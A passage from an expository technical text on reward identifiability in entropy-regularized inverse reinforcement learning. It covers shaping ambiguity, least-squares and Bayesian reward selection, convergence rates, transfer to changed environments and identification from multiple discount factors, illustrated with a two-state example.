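r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V_Q(s') | s,a].

In the version that Kang analyzes, the algorithm maximizes

E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V_Q(s₀)] − c E[r_Q(s,a)²]/4.

Here s₀ is the starting state, c is a positive number, and the first and last averages are over the expert's discounted visits to each state-action pair.

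Kang shows that the first two terms only measure how well the policy fits the expert's actions. The average of V_Q(s) − γV_Q(s') over discounted visits is (1 − γ)E[V_Q(s₀)], because the values of later states cancel. The two terms therefore add up to the average of Q(s,a) − V_Q(s), which is the average log-probability that the softmax policy assigns to the expert's actions. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves this average unchanged, so only the last term, the penalty on squared rewards, distinguishes one feasible reward from another.

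The penalty also shrinks all rewards, so for any fixed c the fitted policy is generally a little more random than the expert's. As c approaches zero, this difference disappears, and with unlimited data the algorithm returns the feasible reward with the smallest average square.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses almost the same criterion, but applies it only within the feasible set. Its least-squares reward is the feasible reward with the smallest average square, where the average weights each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run rather than by discounted visits. Geometrically, this is the point closest to zero on the flat surface of feasible rewards, with distance weighted in the same way.

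The agent in the two-state example spends a quarter of its time in A and three quarters in B. Its least-squares rewards are −0.86 for staying in A, −0.26 for moving to B, 0.29 for staying in B, and −0.32 for moving to A. The average of their squares is 0.13, compared with 0.54 for the log-policy reward.

Heading for B is worth 1.10 more to this agent than heading for A. The rules divide this total differently:

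| Rule | Difference in immediate reward | Difference in future value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-policy reward | 1.10 | 0 |
| Least squares | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| State-only reward | 0 | 1.10 |

Least squares divides the total fairly evenly because two moderate differences have a smaller sum of squares than one large difference with the same total. There is no particular reason for an agent's true reward to be divided this way. The least-squares reward also depends on the transition probabilities and on how often the agent visits each state, so an analyst who studied the same agent in two environments could report two different rewards.

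### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it with data. The posterior odds between two rewards are their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. For two feasible rewards this ratio is 1 however much data there is, so their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. More data usually reduce a prior's influence, but here they only help rule out rewards that don't fit the policy.

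In the model of the two-state agent, x is the weight on being in B and y is the weight on heading there. One analyst starts with independent normal priors for x and y, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, the analyst learns that y + 0.9x = 1.10 and estimates x at 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.74. A colleague whose prior differs only in having a standard deviation of 10 for x estimates x at 1.21, with a standard deviation of 1.10, and watching the agent for longer would not bring the two into agreement.

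Bayesian IRL at least gives a measure of uncertainty, unlike IQ-Learn and adversarial IRL, which each return a single reward. But that measure also comes from the prior, as the two standard deviations show.

In 2020, Sreejith Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method that first groups rewards resulting in similar policies. Cao and colleagues note that, for an entropy-regularized agent, the rewards in a group differ only in the choice of v, so the method can find the right group but not the agent's reward within it.

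### Simplicity and intended use

Some analysts prefer the simplest reward that fits. Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards may change over time, so each period adds another n free numbers. They look for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the record, extending each stretch of time for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy throughout it, then begins a new one. They prove that this yields the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time. But the reward need not be unique, because the algorithm accepts any unchanging reward that works within each stretch. They also propose choosing the reward that requires the fewest features, which they approximate with a convex problem.

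In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose a reward based on its intended use. According to Shehab and colleagues, this framework gives a quantitative way to select the best reward for a given application, and this reward may lie outside the set of rewards that fit the evidence.

A compromise reward can limit the worst error even when it contradicts the evidence. Suppose an analyst knows from another source that the two-state agent cares either about being in B or about heading there, but not both. A planner needs to know how much the agent values being in B, which is 1.22 in the first case and 0 in the second. An estimate of 0.61 is off by 0.61 in both cases, whereas choosing either candidate risks an error of 1.22. A planner who would suffer more from overestimating the value than from underestimating it should choose a lower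 estimate.

### What converges with more data

*Statistical analysis* proves a convergence rate for its two-step method. The observer has a single record of N steps and knows λ and γ. They first estimate the policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional complexity penalty, and then compute the least-squares reward for that estimate.

The error of the estimated policy is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's policy, averaged over the states the expert visits. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the true to the estimated probability of the expert's action. If the analyst's class of policies has roughly D parameters and contains the true policy, the error is at most of order Dτ/N, up to logarithmic factors. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the agent's state no longer depends much on where it started. The squared distance between the estimated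 reward and the least-squares reward is at most of order λ²Dτ/N, again up to logarithmic factors.

Convergence can be slower when states are continuous and the analyst assumes only that the soft Q-values are smooth. If the state has d dimensions and the Q-values have smoothness b (roughly, b derivatives), both errors shrink like

N^(−2b/(2b+d)),

again apart from logarithmic factors. With b = 2 and d = 4 this is 1/√N, so halving the squared error of the reward takes about four times as much data.

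No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. The proof of this lower bound fixes the function v in advance, so the bound holds even for an observer who already knows v. It therefore reflects the difficulty of estimating the policy, not of choosing among feasible rewards.

These rates also assume that the observer can compute the least-squares reward exactly, which requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run visit frequencies. When these are unknown, *Statistical analysis* provides an algorithm that uses only the record. This algorithm adds an error from approximating the transitions with a limited number of basis functions and an error of order 1/√N from the iterative computation.

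Suppose the two-state agent's true reward is 1.22 for being in B and 0 for heading there. As the analyst collects more data, the estimates will still converge to the least-squares reward, about 0.55 for being in B and 0.61 for heading there, so the analyst would become more certain of an incorrect reward.

*Fast Rates* studies maximum causal entropy with n independent trajectories of fixed length and a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. It proves that, with high probability, the KL divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and that of an agent optimal for the inferred reward is at most a constant times the smallest divergence the features allow, plus a term of order 1/n. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank like 1/√n. The result doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

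The squared error in the weights also shrinks like 1/n. In a deterministic environment, if the features can represent the expert's reward, the error is of order λd/n, and no estimator can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In a random environment, the causal-entropy method may need more data. Maximum likelihood might need less, but its objective isn't convex, and *Fast Rates* leaves open whether any practical algorithm can achieve the best possible rate.

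A mistake in the weights adds more to this error the more it affects the agent's behavior, so the weight on a feature that hardly influences behavior can be far off even when the measured error is small. The theorem also assumes that different weights always lead to different behavior.

The two-state example with both features violates this assumption because the policy determines only y + 0.9x. *Fast Rates* notes that its analysis can be extended to such cases by treating weights that lead to the same behavior as equivalent.

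## When a reward that matches the policy is good enough

Whether the ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues count the ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to the user's question. For an entropy-regularized agent, this condition holds for most questions about how policies compare in the original environment, but it fails for many questions about a changed environment.

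### The original environment

Potential shaping adds the same total to every path from a given starting state, so it adds the same amount to every policy's expected total, namely the average of Φ over the starting states. All feasible rewards therefore give the same ranking of policies and the same difference in expected total between any two of them.

The two-state agent, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, starts in A and follows one of two policies. The first always heads for B, and the second picks actions at random. Excluding entropy, the first and second policies earn discounted totals of 10.99 and 5.49 under the state-only reward, and −2.88 and −8.37 under the log-policy reward. The first policy's total is 5.49 higher under both rewards.

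Agreement on the whole ranking is useful because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only the set of optimal ones. If a policy trained on a feasible reward falls 0.3 short of the optimum under that reward, it also falls 0.3 short under the true reward.

Conversely, by Skalse and Abate's theorem on policy order, the ranking of all policies determines a reward r(s,a) up to shaping and a positive scale factor. An observer who doesn't know λ faces exactly this ambiguity, unless the agent acts uniformly at random. Such an observer knows how the true reward ranks every policy in this environment and nothing else about that reward.

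Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity in most kinds of data unproblematic if the goal is to compute an optimal policy and use it in the same environment. Skalse has since taken a stronger position, regarding the ambiguity as a minor problem in practice because most kinds of data reveal the ranking of all policies. Cao and colleagues treat the same ambiguity as the central difficulty because they want to predict behavior after the environment changes. The two groups agree on the mathematics but have different uses in mind. The optimistic view assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the agent. Skalse and colleagues expect the second assumption to fail, since people rarely follow any standard model exactly.

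Even in the original environment, some quantities depend on which feasible reward is used. In the two-state example, the soft value of starting in B exceeds that of starting in A by 0 under the log-policy reward, 1.22 under the state-only reward and 10 under the reward with v = (0, 10). Ratios of total reward are also unreliable. Always heading for B earns twice as much as acting at random under the state-only reward, but under the log-policy reward both totals are negative, so the ratio has no sensible meaning.

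Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares such percentages to temperatures. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is a 1,000% increase in Celsius but only 3.6% in Kelvin. Gao proves that when an economic model has several equivalent versions, the data can determine a quantity only if that quantity is the same in all of them. Otherwise, any precise figure comes from the analyst's choice of version.

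### Swapping two actions

The log-policy reward fails when the environment changes, because an agent that optimizes it follows the old policy π under any transition probabilities and discount factor. Every state has a soft value of zero under this reward, so the transition probabilities and discount factor only multiply zero.

The log-policy reward is in effect the old policy written as a reward. An analyst who used it to forecast the effects of a new regulation would predict that nobody changes their decision rule, which is the assumption Lucas criticized.

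Suppose the two actions in A swap effects, so that staying now takes the agent to B and moving leaves it in A. Nothing changes in B. Suppose also that the state-only reward is the true one, so the agent gets 1.22 for each step in B and nothing in A. The following table shows the results of training a new agent in the changed environment on each of five rewards that explain the original behavior perfectly. The last sets the reward for staying to zero in both states, which makes moving worth 10.99 in A and −10.99 in B.

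| Reward used for training | Heads for B from A | Heads for B from B | Share of time in B | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-only (true) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Least squares | 51% | 78% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Log-policy | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0.61 |
| v = (0, 10) | almost 100% | 4% | 51% | 0.62 |
| Zero for staying | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.00 |

An agent acting at random would spend half its time in B, so the log-policy reward and the reward with v = (0, 10) are hardly better than no reward.

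The log-policy agent still chooses "move" in A 75% of the time, although moving now leaves it in A. The agent with v = (0, 10) leaves B about 96% of the time. Its reward includes a penalty of 9 for entering B and a bonus of 10 for leaving, which cancel in the original environment. After the swap, the penalty still applies to choosing "move" in A, which no longer leads to B. The agent now enters B without the penalty by choosing "stay" in A, then leaves to collect the bonus and repeats the cycle.

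The last agent gets a reward of 10.99 for taking the move action in A. In the original environment, it lost the same amount when it returned from B. Now it can take the move action at every step and remain in A, so it almost never visits B.

The original behavior doesn't show which row is right. If the agent's true reward were the log-policy reward, perhaps because it cared which lever it pulled and not where it ended up, it would spend half its time in B after the swap, and the state-only reward would give the wrong prediction.

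The log-policy reward can also give the wrong policy when the discount factor changes. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the original environment, an agent with the true state-only reward heads for B only 65% of the time, because B's reward comes one step later and now counts for less. An agent with the log-policy reward still heads for B 75% of the time.

### Rewards for actions and rewards for arrivals

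Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping is safe in every environment, which seems to contradict the table. The explanation lies in what the reward is attached to. Their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches:

F(s,a,s') = Φ(s) − γΦ(s').

For any transition probabilities, averaging F over next states gives the correct shaping term. Adding F to a reward is therefore harmless however the transition probabilities change, as long as γ stays the same.

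An observer who reports a reward r(s,a) has already taken that average, using the old probabilities. Write E for averages in the old environment and E' for averages in the new one, and suppose that the reported reward exceeds the true one by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s') | s,a]. This excess equals

Φ(s) − γE'[Φ(s') | s,a] + γ( E'[Φ(s') | s,a] − E[Φ(s') | s,a] ).

The first two terms are proper shaping in the new environment, so they do not change the optimal policy. The last part changes the agent's incentives by rewarding any action that now leads to states of higher potential than it used to.

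For the reward with v = (0, 10), the potential of B exceeds that of A by 8.78. After the swap, staying in A therefore carries an unintended bonus of 0.9 × 8.78 = 7.90, and moving carries an equal penalty. For the log-policy reward, the potential of B is 1.22 lower than that of A, so staying carries a penalty of 1.10 and moving carries an equal bonus. Together, this penalty and bonus turn a true preference of 1.10 for heading to B into a preference of 1.10 for remaining in A.

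The designer could avoid this by assigning the same rewards to the state the agent reaches instead of the action it takes. With v = (0, 10), the reward would be −9.29 for moving from A to B and −1.39 for staying in A, whichever action the agent used. An agent trained on this reward would move from A to B 75% of the time both before and after the swap. This works only because the true reward in the example doesn't depend on the action. If it depended on which lever the agent pulled, this method would produce the wrong policy after the swap.

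Random transitions make things worse, because an S'-redistribution that preserves every action's average reward in one environment can change those averages in another.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that matching the true reward's averages over next states in one environment puts no limit on how far off the averages can be in another. For any true reward R(s,a,s'), any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target number for each state and action, some reward has the same averages as R in the first environment and has the target numbers as its averages in the second, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ. For each such state and action, these requirements are two linear equations in the rewards for the possible next states. The equations never conflict, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

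The size of the difference between the environments doesn't matter. Even if an action's success rate falls only from 90% to 89.9%, we can choose rewards for success and failure that keep the correct average reward before the change and give any average we want after it, though those rewards might have to be extreme. Skalse and colleagues conclude that any data computable from a Q-function, including the policies in this literature, is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer.

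They note that this strong result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the observer assumes a reward of the form r(s,a), the only remaining ambiguity is the n free numbers of shaping. But that assumption may be wrong once the environment changes. If fewer planes land, for example, the taxi driver's average reward for heading to the airport falls even though the driver's preferences stay the same.

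### Distances that ignore shaping

Researchers who test learning algorithms often know the true reward and want to measure how far the learned one is from it. Comparing reward values directly is misleading, since shaping can make two equivalent rewards look very different. EPIC, a distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, converts each reward to a standard form without shaping, then compares the standard forms by their correlation. *STARC* (2023) generalizes the idea to a family of distances and tests many variants, including versions of EPIC.

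One standard form in the STARC family uses the values of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. Let U(s) be the expected discounted reward of that policy from state s. The standard form replaces r(s,a) by

r(s,a) + γE[U(s') | s,a] − U(s).

Shaping adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s') | s,a] to the first term and Φ to U, so these additions cancel. In the original two-state environment, every feasible reward has the same standard form, 0.55 for heading to B and −0.55 for heading to A, so the distance between any two of them is zero.

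After the swap, the true reward still has 0.55 for heading to B from either state. The log-policy reward now has −0.55 for heading to B from A and 0.55 for heading to B from B, so the two standard forms have a correlation of zero. A distance of zero therefore guarantees that two rewards agree only for the environment whose transition probabilities were used to calculate the distance.

EPIC converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping based on the next state, and it does this without using transition probabilities. The researcher chooses which transitions to include in the correlation. With the four possible transitions of the original two-state environment, weighted equally, the distance between the true reward and the log-policy reward is zero. With all eight combinations of state, action and next state, including impossible ones, the correlation is zero and the distance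 is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The zero distance doesn't reflect the failure after the swap, while the distance of 0.71 makes the rewards look very different even to someone who will never change the environment.

### How much the environment can change

Exact transfer requires nearly complete knowledge of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study when all the rewards an observer might infer lead to the same behavior in every environment near the original and under every limit on safety costs. For regularizers that keep every action in use, they prove that this happens if and only if those rewards differ by a constant. This is true however small the neighborhood is, because any neighborhood contains two environments in which only rewards that differ by a constant lead to the same behavior in both. So with two or more states and no restrictions on the reward, one policy never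 guarantees exact transfer.

An observer can mistake a safety limit for a preference. In the earlier example, a rule lets the agent choose the better action at most 75% of the time. An observer who ignored the rule would expect the agent to keep choosing that action 75% of the time after the rule was lifted, but the agent would choose it 88% of the time.

Approximate transfer is easier than exact transfer. If the actions in A slipped 1% of the time instead of being swapped, the unintended bonus and penalty under the reward with v = (0, 10) would be 0.08 instead of 7.90. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) formalizes approximate transfer by calling a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, its optimal policy comes within ε of the best possible total under the true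 reward, with entropy included.

Their results compare environments by the shaping terms that are harmless in each. For n states, these terms form an n-dimensional subspace of the space of rewards. Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other, much as one angle does for two lines. A constant reward belongs to both subspaces, so the smallest principal angle is always zero. If the largest is small too, then every shaping term that is harmless in one environment is nearly harmless in the other. The largest angle θ between environments with transition probabilities P and P' satisfies

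sin θ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/k) × ‖P − P'‖,

where k is the number of actions and the last factor measures the size of the change. For two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the first two factors multiply the change by 9, so patient agents make transfer harder.

For a reward learned from a single expert, the guaranteed ε is proportional to the error in fitting the expert's behavior or to D² sin² θ, whichever is larger. Here D is the largest distance between any two rewards the observer allows. The bound is useful only if D is limited, so an observer who allows v = (0, 1,000,000) can't rely on it even for tiny changes.

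Observing two experts with the same reward in different environments can be enough to recover a reward that works in all environments. If the observer knows both policies exactly, a condition due to Rolland and colleagues is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it isn't enough when the policies are only approximately known. In their example, there are two states, and an agent gets 1 for each step in the good one. Its actions have no effect in the first environment and a very slight effect in the second. Both experts act almost at random, so a reward with the opposite sign, which punishes the agent for being in the good state, fits their behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, an agent trained on that reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible total.

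This happens because the two environments are too similar. In the theorem for two experts, the guaranteed ε is proportional to the fitting error divided by sin²(θ₂/2), where θ₂ is the second-smallest principal angle between the experts' environments. If θ₂ is zero, some reward shaping other than adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged in both environments, and the theorem gives no guarantee. In the example, θ₂ is positive but tiny, so a small fitting error can become a large transfer error.

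For entropy regularization, the constants in the theorem grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) and with the inverse of the regularization weight. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula multiplies the fitting error by more than 10¹⁶, so no realistic data set could give a useful guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, but note that they cover the worst case. Their constants for another regularizer, the Tsallis-1/2 entropy, do not grow exponentially.

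They also tested transfer in a grid world where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and they varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations, from a thousand to a million per expert. They used the inferred reward in a grid with a south wind, and in a windless grid where each action had the effect of a different one, much like the swap above. Transfer improved with stronger wind, which increases the angle between the experts' environments. This supports the theory's account of which experts to observe, although its numerical guarantees are far too pessimistic to plan with.

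### Predictions that survive a change

Economists often need only one prediction, such as the effect of a subsidy, rather than a reward that works in every setting. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for all feasible rewards to lead to the same prediction. These conditions cover almost any change to rewards, available actions or transition probabilities, provided the analyst knows γ and the distribution of the taste shocks.

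Their condition for the most common changes can be stated in terms of shaping. Any two feasible rewards differ by a shaping term. If the change turns every such difference into a shaping term for the new environment, the rewards still give the same optimal policy. Otherwise, the predicted policy depends on which reward the analyst chose.

Adding a known amount to the reward passes this test, because the difference between two rewards stays the same. A fixed tuition subsidy is an example, provided the analyst knows what money is worth in units of reward. Removing an action also passes, as long as the states stay the same, because the differences for the remaining actions don't change. Economists have used such models to predict what would happen if patients could not switch medications. Changing the distribution of the taste shocks also passes.

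Percentage changes usually fail, because a percentage of an unknown reward is an unknown amount. In the two-state example, three changes have the following effects on how often the agent heads for B from A:

| Change | State-only reward | Log-policy reward | v = (0, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 to the reward for each step in B | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Halve the reward for moving from A | 75% | 76% | 96% |
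| Swap the actions in A | 75% | 25% | almost 100% |

Rust's study of bus engines contains a prediction of the second kind. Rust varied the cost of replacing an engine to predict the demand for new engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if this cost rises by a percentage, for example because mechanics' wages rise by 10%, the superintendent's past decisions don't determine how demand responds. Rust got a unique answer by assuming that replacement costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run. Rust would not have needed these assumptions to predict the response to an increase of a fixed amount in the cost of each replacement.

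A reward that matches the policy also fails, except in special cases, when one group's preferences are replaced with another's, as labor economists do to estimate how much of a gap in employment comes from preferences. It generally fails when the transition probabilities change too, as it did in the swap.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The firm pays an entry cost, pays fixed costs while it operates, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Its behavior doesn't determine all three, so analysts commonly set one to zero. If they set the fixed costs to zero, operating looks very profitable, and only high entry costs and scrap values can explain why the firm isn't always in the market. A subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs then looks huge, and the model predicts that the firm will enter and leave repeatedly to collect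 it. The agent with v = (0, 10) made the same kind of round trip. If analysts set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry costs may be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

The problem also appears in real data. An earlier model by Paul Scott, one of the three economists, describes how American landowners choose between crops and other uses, and assumes that some of the costs of switching between uses are zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices of farmland as evidence about the value of each state, which choices alone don't reveal. They used this evidence to reject the assumption of zero costs. The model gave the same estimate with and without that assumption for how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But the two versions predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting crops,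 such as a fertilizer tax would cause.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that an analyst must be able to predict people's behavior after a change to determine its effect on their welfare, but that correct predictions can still leave more than one possible answer about welfare.

### Estimating the policy for a new environment

Once an analyst has chosen one feasible reward, transfer becomes a statistical problem. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer from a source environment, where an expert's behavior was recorded, to a target environment that may differ in its transition probabilities, discount factor and regularization weight. They assume that the reward r(s,a) is the same in both environments, that the expert is optimal in the source, and that the analyst knows the average reward of some anchor policy in every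 state. The last assumption selects a single reward from the feasible set. Setting the reward of one action to zero in every state is a special case of this assumption.

The obvious method is to estimate the reward from the source data, then treat it as correct and solve the target problem. Any error in solving the source equations passes directly into the target reward. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that this removes the first-order effect of those errors, so a small error in the source solution has a much smaller effect on the target solution. Errors from limited target data remain. The joint method also requires the source data to cover the states and actions that the best target policy would visit, which is hard if the two environments are very different. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with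 the theory.

With unlimited data, the two methods return the same policy, which the anchor determines. If an analyst of the two-state agent assumed that staying has zero reward, both methods would converge to the policy in the last row of the first table, under which the agent almost never visits B.

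## What a second discount factor or environment adds

The five rewards in the swap example explain the agent's original behavior equally well but predict different behavior after the swap, so an observer could test them by also watching the agent after the swap. If the agent still headed for B 75% of the time from both states, the state-only reward would be the only one of the five that fits both policies. But infinitely many other rewards explain the original behavior, so the observer needs to know whether a second policy would rule out all the wrong ones.

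### One reward written two ways

Suppose that two agents share a reward r and a weight λ but differ in their discount factors, their transition probabilities or both. They could also be one agent at two different times. Theorem 1 gives an expression for the reward from each policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s') | s,a]

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s') | s,a].

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

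V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s') | s,a] − V₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[V₂(s') | s,a] = λ log( π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s) ).

The observer knows the right-hand side and every coefficient on the left. With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, which are the two agents' soft values. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 equations for 200 unknowns, although some of the equations may be redundant.

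The solution is not unique if the observer can add functions w₁ and w₂ to the soft values without changing the left-hand side, which requires

w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s') | s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s') | s,a] for every state and action.

Each side of the equation is a shaping term, so the remaining ambiguity consists of the shaping terms that the two agents' problems share. Cao and colleagues call a pair of problems *value-distinguishing* if the equation forces at least one of w₁ and w₂ to be constant, in which case the other is constant too. By their Theorem 2, at most one reward, up to a constant, explains both policies for such a pair.

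No number of observed agents can determine the reward's additive constant. Adding a constant c to the reward raises all of an agent's soft values by c/(1 − γ), where γ is that agent's discount factor, and so leaves every agent's policy unchanged.

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly because it refers to all possible functions w₁ and w₂. Rolland and colleagues reduce it to computing the rank of a matrix. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the two agents' transition probabilities for that action. Stacking these blocks for all k actions gives a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, whose rank is the number of independent equations on w₁ and w₂. The rank is at most 2n − 1 because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. By their Theorem 3, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant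 if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

The test uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can run it before collecting any data on behavior.

If the rank is 2n − 1, the other nk − 2n + 1 equations test whether the two agents share a reward. The problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 301 such equations.

### The two-state agent at γ = 0.5

Suppose the state-only reward is the true one in the two-state example, and the observer sees a second agent with γ = 0.5 in the original environment. This less patient agent heads for B with probability 0.648 from either state, compared with 0.75 for the agent with γ = 0.9.

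Write d₁ for the difference in soft value between B and A at γ = 0.9, and d₂ for the same difference at γ = 0.5. Comparing the equations for moving and staying in A gives

0.9 d₁ − 0.5 d₂ = log(0.75/0.25) − log(0.648/0.352) = 0.488.

Comparing the equations for staying in B and staying in A gives

0.5 d₂ − 0.1 d₁ = 0.488.

Adding the two gives 0.8 d₁ = 0.977, so d₁ = 1.22, and d₂ is also 1.22. Up to a constant, only one feasible reward has this difference in soft value, and it is 1.22 higher in B than in A whichever action the agent takes. The observer can therefore infer from two policies that the reward depends only on the state, which the observer had to assume to get this answer from one policy.

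The rewards that give the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9 give different ones at γ = 0.5. An agent with the log-policy reward would still go to B 75% of the time, but one with the reward from v = (0, 10) would do so only 5% of the time. At γ = 0.5, the bonus of 10 for leaving B at the next step is worth 5, which is less than the penalty of 9 for entering.

The system has four equations but rank 3, which leaves one condition that the policies must meet. If the agents share a reward, the log-odds of heading for B from B minus the log-odds of heading for B from A must be the same for both agents. If the impatient agent headed for B 65% of the time from A but 80% from B, no common reward could explain the two policies.

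Observing the agent after the swap, with γ = 0.9 in both environments, would also give rank 3 and lead to the same reward. Observing it at a second known λ would add no information, because the shaping terms don't depend on λ.

### One environment and two discount factors

If both agents face the same transition probabilities, the equation for the remaining ambiguity becomes

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[ γ₁w₁(s') − γ₂w₂(s') | s,a ].

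The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, u equals some constant c, and so does w₁ − w₂. Solving these two equations shows that w₁ and w₂ are constant, so the observer can identify the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues' Corollary 5 states this in terms of a matrix, formed by subtracting every other action's transition matrix from that of one reference action and stacking the differences. Two different discount factors identify the reward if and only if this matrix has rank n − 1. They note that this is also the condition under which one policy is enough if the reward depends only on the state.

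The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If some non-constant u has the same expected next value for every action, call that expected value z(s). Then

w₁ = (u − γ₂z)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and w₂ = (u − γ₁z)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

satisfy the equation, and neither is constant. Adding the corresponding shaping term to the reward changes the reward by more than a constant but leaves both policies unchanged.

The condition fails if the actions have different effects in too few states. A state where all k actions have the same effect adds nothing to the rank, and any other state adds at most k − 1. In an environment with ten states and two actions, the actions must therefore have different effects in at least nine states.

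A second discount factor can also fail to identify the reward when the agent's choices affect only the spread of outcomes. For example, suppose a gambler can be poor, comfortable or rich. When comfortable, the gambler can stay put or take a fair bet that leads to poverty or riches with equal probability. A poor or rich gambler returns to being comfortable whatever they do. Adding 1 to the reward for being rich and subtracting 1 from the reward for being poor leaves the bet exactly as attractive as before, at every discount factor. Observing many gamblers with different degrees of patience therefore cannot reveal whether they would rather be rich or poor. If the observer also saw them bet at odds of 60 to 40, the change in their behavior would reveal the preference.

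A third discount factor sometimes helps where two fail. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the action changes the chances of reaching the first two states but not the third. The first two states lead to the third with different probabilities, so an action first affects the chance of being in the third state two steps later. Two discount factors give rank 4, but the test for identifying the reward requires rank 5. With three discount factors and n states, there are 3n unknowns and the test requires rank 3n − 1, which is 8 here. The ranks they report imply that any three different discount factors reach that rank.

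Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors are enough in a one-dimensional problem with a quadratic reward, Gaussian noise and a state that responds linearly to the action. The result requires the action to shift the mean of the next state. If the action affects only the variance, two discount factors are not enough, as in the gambler example.

### Variables the agent cannot affect

Many models contain *exogenous variables*, whose next values depend only on their current values and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Examples are the weather for a driver and the economy for a small firm.

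Rolland and colleagues prove in Corollary 6 that if the state includes such a variable, we cannot identify the reward, even up to a constant, by observing any number of agents. This is true even if the variable behaves differently in each agent's environment. Suppose we add a bonus for every sunny day to a driver's reward. For any given climate and discount factor, the driver's expected bonus is the same on every route, so the bonus never changes a choice. A variable with m possible values leaves at least m numbers in the reward undetermined, one of which is the overall constant.

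The observer can still learn how the weather affects the driver's choices. If the driver avoids the highway in the rain, the observer can infer from the policies how much the rain reduces the highway's appeal relative to other roads, but not how much the driver values a sunny day. The missing information is harmless as long as the driver can't influence the weather, but it matters if someone wants to use the reward to predict whether the driver will move to a sunnier city.

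### Nearly identical environments and noisy estimates

The rank test has a yes-or-no answer, but two environments that pass can still be nearly useless in practice. In the two-state example, if both agents head for B equally often from either state, the two equations reduce to

d₁ = (difference in log-odds of heading for B)/(γ₁ − γ₂).

A small difference between the discount factors therefore magnifies errors in the estimated policies. Suppose the observer knows the policy at γ = 0.9 exactly but misjudges the other agent's probability of heading for B by one percentage point in both states. The table below shows the inferred difference in soft value, which should be 1.22.

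| Second discount factor | True probability | Estimate one point too low | Estimate one point too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.89 | 74.8% | 6.45 | −4.15 |

With a second discount factor of 0.89, the same small error can reverse the sign. The rank is 3 in both rows, so the rank test doesn't reveal the problem.

Cao and colleagues recommend looking at the singular values of the system, which measure how strongly its left-hand side responds to different directions of change in the soft values. The smallest singular value is always zero because the system can't determine the constant. The second smallest, σ, measures how well the system determines everything else. If the total error in the right-hand side is δ, the error in the soft values can be as large as δ/σ. Cao and colleagues therefore want the ratio of the largest singular value to σ to be small.

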